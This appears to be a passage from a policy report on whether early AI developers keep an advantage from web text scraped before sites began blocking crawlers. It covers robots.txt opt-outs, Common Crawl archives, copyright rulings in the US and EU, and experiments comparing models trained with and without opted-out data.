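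Some of the text that an agent reads for a user may reach a training run, though reading one page for one person is a slow way to build a corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti give the example of a site that refuses GPTBot but allows ChatGPT-User, the crawler that fetches a page when someone asks ChatGPT about it. The page's text can then appear in the conversation, and a company that trains on its users' conversations would also be training on that text.

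A developer can also pay someone else to do the scraping. Zyte found commercial scrapers named on 7.1% of the pages it checked, about half the share that named AI crawlers. Only 321 of the 11,100 sites shut out Diffbot, the commercial scraper that sites refused most often. The CMA has barred Google, but no other company, from paying a third party to crawl a site that has opted out.

A firewall or a service such as Cloudflare can stop a crawler even when the robots.txt file permits it. Cloudflare does this with its default block on pages with advertisements and with Turnstile, its free test for telling people from bots. Surveys of robots.txt miss these blocks. Mehri and colleagues requested the robots.txt files of 600 sites and had to count the seven that blocked the request as unrestricted. Firewalls may also turn the advantage of being unknown into a disadvantage, since a firewall that admits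 only visitors it recognizes will block a new company's crawler first.

So a developer willing to ignore or evade the rules can collect more text than the robots.txt figures suggest, while a newcomer whose crawler identifies itself accurately and stops when a site blocks it may be able to collect less.

### New ways to state a preference

A robots.txt file sets rules for crawlers by name, but many site owners care more about how their text is used after it is collected. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the robots.txt standard, has a working group on AI preferences. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) said that many of the groups developing such standards needed more varied participants and more activity. A separate draft from late 2024, described in the Web Almanac, would let owners set rules for individual pages.

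Companies have meanwhile produced their own versions. Cloudflare created a line called Content-Signal that lets a site state separate preferences for search, AI answers and training. Mehri and colleagues found it on 26 of their 569 sites. An earlier idea, a "noai" tag in the page itself, appeared on fewer than 0.2% of the sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined. The shared opt-out that four large developers have promised for 2027 may do better because they have agreed in advance to honour it. All of these are still requests, so they would make refusals clearer but no harder to ignore.

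### The old web in Common Crawl

The argument for a grandfathered advantage depends on entrants being unable to get the pages that incumbents copied before sites began refusing crawlers. The main reason to doubt this is Common Crawl's archive of past snapshots, because a site that refuses Common Crawl's crawler today keeps its pages out of future snapshots but does not remove them from earlier ones.

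Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much closed text is still available this way. They sampled FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset of educational pages from Common Crawl, using only web addresses that belong to the million most popular sites. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. An entrant whose crawler obeys the sites' rules could no longer collect that text, but it could still download the dataset.

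Incumbents have relied on this material too. Filtered versions of Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's first Llama model, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. Anyone with enough storage can therefore obtain much of the data those developers used in their early models.

Text already in circulation would be difficult to withdraw. Even if a publisher persuaded Common Crawl to delete its pages, copies would remain in corpora already built from them, such as C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. No one can recall these corpora, which had each been downloaded at least 100,000 times when Longpre and colleagues examined them.

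The archive is still an incomplete substitute for an incumbent's collection. Common Crawl visits only a fraction of the web. Its snapshots contained valid robots.txt files for an average of 409,000 of the million most-visited sites, although about 556,000 of those sites had one in September 2025. Successive snapshots fill some of the gaps, but a firm that ran its own large crawler before 2023 probably holds pages that Common Crawl never saved. The archive also lacks whatever a site has published since the site began refusing Common Crawl's crawler.

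People may be posting less new text on some subjects, which would leave less for blocked crawlers to miss. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not readily available. If people ask chatbots questions they once asked in public, old forum posts will take longer to go out of date, so both incumbents' archives and the public snapshots will stay useful for longer.

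Entrants can therefore still access most of the old web. They lack the pages that only private crawlers saved and, if they respect sites' refusals to be crawled, the newer text from those sites.

### Archives and researchers

Site owners who want to keep AI companies out often refuse other crawlers too. Among the sites in the 2024 audit that refused at least one organisation's crawler, 32.3% refused the Internet Archive. Longpre and colleagues explain that some sites block archives to prevent AI developers from getting their pages from them. Others refuse every crawler because listing the AI ones individually is too much work.

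Researchers lose access in both cases. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many in fields unrelated to AI. Some sites' terms allow non-commercial use, but their robots.txt files disallow academic crawlers along with commercial ones. Noroozian and colleagues add that libraries, museums and other institutions that preserve web pages face the same problem, because a crawler's name does not reliably indicate its purpose.

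Organisations that want their material to circulate can still have reasons to limit crawlers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that crawlers caused 65% of its most expensive traffic. Its bandwidth use for downloads of images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, and it struggled to serve human readers during sudden peaks. Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to reuse, so a limit on crawlers there would serve to protect the servers rather than to enforce copyright or obtain payment.

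## Does the law let early scrapers keep what they took?

So far, early scrapers have kept nearly everything that matters to them. Lawmakers have exempted little of it outright, and much depends on unfinished court cases. A court can also treat a developer's files, its trained models and its freedom to train again differently in the same ruling.

### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law allows copying without permission if the use is fair. Ropes & Gray list the four factors that judges weigh: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. It counts in a use's favour if it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. AI developers argue that training is transformative because a model learns patterns from a text. Copyright owners reply that developers copy whole works to build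 commercial products that can replace the originals.

None of the four fair use factors depends on whether the copying happened before or after a certain date, so a ruling that training is fair use would help entrants as well as incumbents.

Timing can still matter indirectly because it can affect how a developer obtains its copy. A separate federal law forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. An entrant may break that law if it gets around a login or paywall today to copy a page that another firm copied in 2021, when the page was open.

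Old claims also expire. Copyright owners normally have three years to sue, though many courts start counting only when the owner discovered the copying or should have. An owner can argue that each new training run makes new copies and so creates a new claim. The time limit therefore protects scrapers better from claims over old copying than from claims over continued use of the files.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

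*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors, is the clearest example of the law treating files and models differently. Judge William Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025, and the parties settled that August. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, published the judge's summary of the ruling.

| Anthropic's copies | Ruling | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Copies made to train its models | Fair use | The models stay in service |
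| Printed books it bought and scanned | Fair use | Anthropic keeps the scans |
| Pirated books in a permanent library | Not fair use | Anthropic must destroy the files |

Alsup objected to the library partly because Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again. He also doubted that a developer could lawfully download a pirated book, even to train on it immediately and then delete it (quoted on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). He did not need to decide that point, so it remains open.

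The settlement covers 482,460 books at about $3,000 each. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), that is four times the usual legal minimum of $750. Some authors objected that the maximum for wilful infringement is $150,000. The court replied that they might have lost at trial and received nothing.

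The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that Anthropic must destroy all files it downloaded from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated books, and any copies of those files, unless it is legally required to preserve them. Scanned copies are exempt, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*.

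Anthropic did not have to retrain or delete any model. It told the court that neither collection was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. That statement does not cover models it never released. One author asked for the models to be deleted, but the court said this went beyond the settlement. The court did not decide whether a judge could order deletion after a trial.

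In return for the $1.5 billion, the authors gave up claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic does later. The settlement therefore did not include a licence for future use. If Anthropic trained a new model on one of these books in 2027, the author could sue again, and Anthropic would have to rely on fair use.

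Some of the litigation continues. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed by early September, two from law firms seeking fees and one from an author unhappy with the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own suits.

#### Can an entrant buy and scan books too?

Alsup's ruling on scanned books lets entrants lawfully build a similar collection, but they have to pay for it. *Worried About AI Monopoly?* (Carrier and Slater, 2025) argues that this cost would protect the largest companies. Google has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars scanning 40 million books, and Carrier and Slater think only other technology giants could match it. If courts forbid pirated collections, every other developer would have to scan books for itself. Authors would still gain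 little, because a developer could buy one second-hand copy of each book.

The argument is right that buying and scanning books is expensive, but it understates how many companies can afford it. Anthropic, founded in 2021, bought and scanned books on a large scale, and an entrant may not need 40 million books. Google's lead in books also comes from an expensive scanning project, so it is not a grandfathered advantage.

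### When training harms the market for books

Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he warned that other developers might lose. He agreed that training was transformative and gave more weight to the fourth factor, the effect on the market.

Chhabria's main concern was market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce huge numbers of new ones, which might reduce sales of the originals even if no new novel copies any passage from them. He thought this could often defeat a fair use defence. But Meta won because the plaintiffs had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025).

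The authors had focused on two other harms: that Meta's Llama models could repeat short passages of their books, and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. He did not decide a claim about Meta's use of file-sharing networks to download pirated books.

The decision protects Meta only against the thirteen authors who sued. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, Chhabria rejected the argument that making developers pay would harm the public interest. An author with sales figures showing market dilution could bring a stronger case against Meta over the same models.

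Scholars disagree about whether dilution should count. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) calls it a speculative, collective harm that copyright is poorly suited to address because it is a set of individual rights. Sag's objection has some force, because an author may be unable to show which of many new books cost her a sale. Chhabria's view is easier to defend where a model's output competes closely with a particular kind of work.

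### The appeal court ruling against ROSS

The first ruling on AI training from a federal appeals court went against a small start-up, ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each court decision. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 practice questions, each paired with passages from decisions that answered it well or badly. ROSS trained its software on these questions and passages.

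On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. ROSS had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at comparable prices, and some law firms had switched. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

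The ruling leaves the question open for generative AI. ROSS's software only returned passages from a store of about ten million public court decisions, so the court did not have to decide how to treat a model that produces original text. ROSS was also a direct substitute for the product it copied, while how much a general chatbot competes with a source varies from one source to another. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and the main suits against AI developers are in New York and California.

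Rights holders still expect the reasoning to spread. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the court's analysis threatens generative AI companies' fair use defenses. That argument is most plausible for products that do the same job as their sources, such as a news summary that saves someone from reading the article. ROSS has asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

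The case also shows how copyright can favour an established firm. Thomson Reuters trains its own AI search on the same headnotes and can refuse them to a rival. Like Google's control of its search logs, this advantage does not depend on timing.

### The suits against OpenAI and Microsoft

The next major decision should come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is overseeing about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by the Authors Guild and The New York Times. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide fair use without a trial. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, but he had not yet ruled on the question.

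These cases cover far more material than *Bartz*. The news publishers alone assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Damages would exceed $8 billion if every work qualified for the $750 minimum, though many may not. The briefs OpenAI has cited in its support include one from the US government.

Pirated books are at issue here too. PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026) summarises Microsoft's defence that OpenAI downloaded collections of them for transformative training and that Microsoft downloaded nothing. Sag argues that where a developer got its books should count only as part of the market factor, not as a separate use. If Stein agrees, OpenAI could win on books that Alsup's approach would have treated as unlawfully acquired. If he follows Alsup,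 OpenAI could keep its models but still owe money for the files it downloaded.

The New York Times has asked a court for money and for the destruction of training sets and models that contain its articles. American copyright law allows judges to order infringing copies destroyed.

### Does a European opt-out reach old copies?

European Union law has a specific exception for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) rather than a general fair use rule. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out. For material published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of.

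The directive does not say what happens to a copy that a developer made before the opt-out. Two readings are plausible, and both can be applied to the earlier example of the forum that allowed crawlers in 2021 and barred them in 2024.

On the first reading, a copy is lawful if it was lawful when it was made. Firm A copied the posts lawfully in 2021, and the directive lets it keep copies for as long as it needs them for mining. Early scrapers would then have a real exemption, because Firm A could train a model on the posts in 2027 while Firm B could not collect them.

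On the second reading, each training run involves further copying, because software must load and reproduce the text. The 2024 opt-out would then cover Firm A's 2027 run, and both firms would need permission. The forum could also argue that Firm A no longer needed the files once it had finished its first model.

A German case gives the first reading some support. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while assembling a dataset. The website's terms forbade automated downloading, but only in ordinary language. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION and asked whether software available in 2021 could have interpreted those terms. That ties the validity of an opt-out to the time of copying, but it doesn't settle what happens when someone reuses an old file for new training.

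In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics its models could reproduce. The court held that the lyrics memorised in the models were copies and that the mining exception did not cover them. On that view, a developer could collect a text lawfully and still infringe copyright by keeping a model that had memorised it.

A developer can voluntarily apply recent opt-outs to older crawls, as the makers of the Swiss model Apertus did.

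### The AI Act's later date for older models

The EU's AI Act comes closer to grandfathering in the ordinary sense. Since 2 August 2025, developers releasing a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to adopt a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

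The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines soften the duty further. They do not require a developer to retrain an older model, or make it unlearn material, where this is impossible for actions already taken or would be a disproportionate burden. The developer must disclose and justify any resulting gap in compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay rules on high-risk systems, but left the 2027 date for older models unchanged.

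This exemption is generous but applies only to old models. It depends on the model's release date, not on when the developer collected the data, so OpenAI cannot use it for a model released in 2026, even if much of the text dates from 2019. Developers replace their leading models so often that few customers will still depend on the exempt ones by August 2027.

The Act also leaves copyright law to determine whether an opt-out made in 2024 applies to a file copied in 2021, even though it requires copyright policies to respect valid opt-outs.

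### Orders to delete a model

A deletion order can take away both the data and what a firm has built with it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has obtained several. The order over Amazon's Alexa is one example, and two others show how the remedy works:

- Everalbum ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about face recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the photos and the face recognition models it had developed with them.
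- WW, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a diet app that the FTC said had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In 2022 it agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

None of the FTC's orders in these cases applied to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. One reason is that the FTC based the cases on broken promises to users and violations of children's privacy, and it does not enforce copyright. Most people whose blogs OpenAI copied have never been its customers or received any promise from it.

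Deletion would also be a much harsher remedy for a large language model than it was for Everalbum, which built its face recognition on a defined collection of users' photos. A frontier model learns from text by millions of people, and nobody can easily remove one person's share from the parameters. Deleting the whole model would destroy the value of everything the developer had collected lawfully, so a judge might well find a payment or a filter on outputs more proportionate. Political support for such orders has also weakened. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a review of past FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation.

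These obstacles make deletion unlikely but not impossible. A copyright owner could overcome the first obstacle by suing, as The New York Times has done. The possibility of deletion alone may affect a settlement, since a developer would pay a great deal to avoid losing its main product.

### Must developers reveal what they used?

Copyright owners often cannot sue or ask for payment because they don't know whether a developer copied their work. California's AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would require developers to document copyrighted material they know they used and to answer owners who ask about their own work. The state Assembly passed a version in June 2025, and the Senate carried the bill over into 2026.

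The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and other groups representing creative workers supported the bill, arguing that people cannot enforce rights over copying they cannot see. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that having to identify owners would crush small developers and strengthen the largest ones.

Carrier and Slater explain why that work could be hard. No official registry covers all copyrighted material, and links go out of date. Authors and publishers may not know which of them controls the right to license a book for training. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and record-keeping over many customers.

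The *Bartz* settlement suggests that identifying copyright owners is manageable, at least for books. Its administrator matched pirated files to copyright registrations and reached owners connected with 99.5% of the listed works. The court put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or roughly $31 per book, including the cost of handling claims and payments. But the settlement left out unregistered works and books without a standard identification number, whose owners are harder to identify. For web pages, the cost would be much higher if a developer had to identify every owner, and much lower if it only had to search its files when an owner supplied a copy.

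A disclosure law could also burden incumbents, because an early scraper may have to reconstruct what its engineers downloaded years ago, while a new company can record the source of each file as it collects it. Disclosure would also expose the incumbent to legal claims over what it collected then. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small firms. Under the AI Act's template for training summaries, most developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, but small and medium-sized firms list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

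### Exempt, paid for or at risk

| Part of the advantage | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models on the EU market before August 2025 | Largely exempt from retraining under the AI Act, but still open to copyright claims |
| Open pages copied in the EU before an opt-out | The original copying is probably lawful, but new training on the files is disputed |
| Anthropic's past copying of the 482,460 listed books | Paid for, subject to appeals, and the pirated files must go |
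| Printed books that a developer bought and scanned | Paid for, and fair use according to one trial judge |
| OpenAI's scraped articles and pirated books | At risk until the courts rule |
| Models trained on that material | At risk, though deletion is less likely than damages |

The outright exemptions are therefore narrow. The legal status of the most valuable assets, the large American archives and the current models trained on them, depends on future rulings. A win for OpenAI would reduce the legal risk to its archive, but it would also reduce the risk for an entrant training on the old pages in Common Crawl.

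If OpenAI loses, the type of remedy will affect competition more than the amount OpenAI has to pay. Damages for past copying would not change an entrant's costs, as in Schmalensee's model. An order to destroy the files and models, or a statutory licence that charged for old copies as well as new ones, would put OpenAI and the entrant on more equal terms.

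## How much worse is a model trained only on data that is still open?

The most careful experiments, which used small models, compared training with and without the pages that now block AI crawlers. They found almost no difference in general knowledge and a modest difference in medical knowledge. Some large models have also been trained without those pages, but they differ from their competitors in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the missing data.

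### The data compliance gap

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on all the collected data and an otherwise identical model trained only on data from sites that had not opted out. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages from Common Crawl. To make a compliant version, they removed sites whose robots.txt files, as of January 2025, disallowed any of eleven AI crawlers or all crawlers. This removed 8% of the tokens, and the sites that lost the most documents were mainly in news, science and health.

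They then trained one model on each version, both with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and gave both models ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They trained a third model on data that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) |
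|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 32.0% | 52.2% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 32.0% | 57.5% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 31.8% | 55.2% |

The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from WinoGrande. On the other nine tests, it averages 0.3 points lower than the model trained on everything. Each WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%, and none of the models did much better. The results are best read as showing no detectable difference between the models, not as evidence that removing text helps.

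Fan and colleagues did find differences on Pinocchio, a test of several kinds of factual knowledge. The compliant model was worse at facts that come from tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting false claims that people wrote to fool a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that scientific and biomedical sites supply much of this structured information, and that newspapers help a model reject false claims.

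Removing the news publishers didn't hurt performance on questions about political claims or about facts that change over time. One reason is that other sites republish news. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with a New York Times article. In the compliant corpus, 0.267% did, about three quarters of the original share. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by obeying robots.txt files, which is less than it would lose if no copies of the journalism were available.

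### Adding the closed pages back late

Training a new model for every question is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also used a cheaper method. They took a compliant model near the end of its training and finished training several copies of it, making smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters. They trained one copy only on compliant text, and each of the others on compliant text plus closed pages from one field. They did this once with a model already trained on 90 billion tokens, adding 10 billion more, and once with a model trained on 1.6 trillion, adding 100 billion.

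Only the medical pages made a consistent difference. In the longer training run, they raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and the score on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run, the score on the claims rose by only 0.6 points and the PubMedQA score fell slightly.

The nine medical sites also supplied the most text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from ten news sites and 1.4 billion from six science and mathematics sites. Medicine may stand out because it had more closed text, and a larger set of closed news or science pages might have helped too.

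If the late method works for larger models, an entrant could train mostly on open text and license a specialist collection for the final stage. That would cost far less than licensing everything an incumbent once copied.

### Why the gap could be larger for a leading developer

Both main models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the compliant one was trained on different text but the same amount. A leading developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find would have to replace the missing 8%, repeat other text or train on less.

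Small models also store too little knowledge to lose much when articles are removed. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about New York Times articles, with four options each. The model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, against 25% for guessing. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 89.8% without being shown the articles. Some of that score may come from reasoning well about the options, but a large model clearly has more knowledge to lose. Fan and colleagues add that their models were too small to test reliably on mathematics and science, where much of the difficulty lies in reasoning.

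The ten general tests date from 2016 to 2021 and mostly cover things that many websites explain. They don't include the long programming and research tasks that companies now use AI models for. The opt-outs are also nearly two years old, and owners have since had easier ways to opt out.

The full corpus was itself incomplete, because it lacked pages that sites published after blocking Common Crawl's crawler. Fan and colleagues therefore measured the value of old pages that anyone can still download. Pages that only an incumbent's private crawler saved could be worth more or less. Blocking also affects counts of opt-outs. In *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), 2.9% of sampled Slovak sites in Common Crawl's list had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.8% of those missing from it, and sites that block Common Crawl account for the difference.

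### Apertus, a large model that respects opt-outs

The largest practical test is Apertus, a pair of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

The team listed the million English sites and the million non-English sites that contribute the most text to two large public corpora. It collected their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site refused AI crawlers, the team removed it from all crawls made between 2013 and 2024. It kept sites whose files it could not retrieve. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

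The results below are averages from the team's own tests of models before their final training as assistants. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes Qwen, and Meta, which makes Llama, have not published their models' training data. OLMo 2 and Apertus come with their training data.

| Model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 53.2% |
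| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8% | 72.5% |

Apertus 8B is about as good as its competitors, helped by its strength in many languages, but Apertus 70B falls 8 to 14 points behind Llama and Qwen on factual knowledge. Missing pages may contribute, but they are probably not the main cause. Apertus 70B scored only 2 points higher than Apertus 8B on facts after training on much the same text, while the larger Llama scored 13.5 points higher than the smaller one. OLMo 2 also beat Apertus 70B with fewer than half the parameters. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, too low for the large model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation, reporting that doubling the rate gave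 better results in trials.

The training data for Apertus 1.5 still excludes old crawls of sites that have since opted out, and the model improves on the first version in nearly every test. According to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The gap reflects differences in funding and aims as well as data. In EPFL's announcement, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), project leader Imanol Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models".

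The Swiss team also found that how much data a developer loses by complying depends heavily on how it treats sites whose preferences it doesn't know. For one large collection of web pages with images, excluding the sites known to have opted out removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only sites whose robots.txt files the team had on record would have removed 96%. A law that required developers to show permission for every page could therefore leave entrants with far less data than one that required them to honour refusals.

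### Models trained only on openly licensed text

Some researchers have accepted that stricter standard. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse for any purpose. Its 30 sources include research papers, government documents, computer code, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of YouTube videos. The team left out sources where it suspected someone other than the owner had attached the licence.

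To compare the Common Pile with ordinary web text, the team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. FineWeb, a well-filtered selection of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests. The Common Pile gave the best results on the two tests of academic knowledge but did much worse on everyday common sense. Kandpal and colleagues think openly licensed collections contain too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport. For common sense, access to ordinary people's websites may therefore matter more to an entrant than access to famous publishers, and most ordinary websites remain open to crawlers.

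The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens and beat models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at programming. The second was trained on 2 trillion tokens and roughly matched Llama 2.

Both were well behind Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Comma could not easily have been trained on that much, because the second model was already trained on some sources up to 16 times, and a model learns less from text each time it is repeated. Openly licensed text was therefore good enough to train a model that matched the leading small models of 2023, but there was too little of it to match those of 2025.

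Later projects have added to the supply of open data but differ on what counts as open. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection built mainly around Dutch, excludes licences that require adaptations to be shared on the same terms, on the grounds that a model might count as an adaptation. The Common Pile accepts such licences. Wikipedia uses one, so a cautious developer might have to leave Wikipedia out of its training data.

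### How much text there is, and which kinds matter most

Raw text is plentiful. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, probably over 100 trillion tokens, and grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month. Typical training sets range from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens. Common Corpus, another large collection of open text, has about 2 trillion.

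Good text is much scarcer, because the crawl includes duplicates, advertisements and junk. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025) obtained 29 trillion tokens of usable English from 114 monthly crawls, a total that counts a page again each time it reappears in a later month. Developers then discard most of what is left. Apertus 1.5 uses only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rates highest for most of its non-English web text. A developer that has used up the best tenth of the web can still turn to the next tenth, so quality falls gradually as good text runs short.

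Recent training choices suggest that code and mathematics matter more than their share of the web would imply. They made up about 15% of the text-only data in the main stages of Apertus 1.5's training, and 41% in the last stage before the team trained the model to handle long documents, as the share of general web pages fell. The team kept each new source only if it improved results in a small trial. This evidence is indirect because no trial compared code, books and expert writing with an equal amount of ordinary web text. Much of the mathematics also came from web pages.

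The closing of the web affects these kinds of text differently. Programmers publish a great deal of code under open licences, and Comma's programming scores show how well a small model can perform when trained on it. Recent books are mostly in copyright, so an entrant has to buy and scan them. Fan and colleagues found their clearest gap in expert writing, but an entrant can get some of it elsewhere. The Common Pile includes openly licensed medical papers from PubMed Central, an American government archive. It also includes Stack Exchange, which Fan and colleagues had to remove because of its robots.txt file, but whose users' answers carry an open licence. An 8% loss of tokens therefore overstates what a resourceful entrant must do without.

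### How quickly text goes out of date

A model can learn a language from very old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931 with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. The two did similarly well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The modern model scored higher on knowledge questions, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved its lead. Bad scans probably explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) also reports reasonable language understanding from a smaller model trained on even older text.

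Differences of a few years are more relevant to an incumbent's archive. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate small models on web text from single years between 2013 and 2025 and tested each on text from every other year. They measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, and compared each model with one trained on the test year itself:

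extra loss = loss of the model trained on year s, tested on year t − loss of the model trained on year t, tested on year t

The extra loss grew steadily with the gap between the year of the training text and the year of the test text. It was larger when the training text was the older of the two, as is usual for a model in use. Part of the change came from Common Crawl, which began visiting many more sites in 2017, so the results don't measure the ageing of the web alone. They also don't measure how many customers a developer would lose by using older text.

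*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about models trained on old Polish texts, cites earlier evidence that making a model larger does not, by itself, fix its weakness on text written after its training period. It also cites Luu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that further training recovered only part of the lost performance.

Text goes out of date faster in some subjects than in others. Li and colleagues trained models on web text from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time, and tested the effect of mixing in older text. The older text improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, a long-established programming library, but worsened them on Stack Overflow questions and on PyTorch, a library that changes quickly. On general web text, models trained on each new month without the older text lost much of what they had learned from earlier pages. Training on a mixture of new and old text nearly matched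 retraining from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computing. An old archive therefore keeps some of its value as a supplement to new text.

For some tasks, the age of the training text hardly matters. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a finance task on which even the models with the oldest training text did well and the most current model had only a small lead. The paper suggests that giving every model its final training on text from before 1999 may have reduced that lead.

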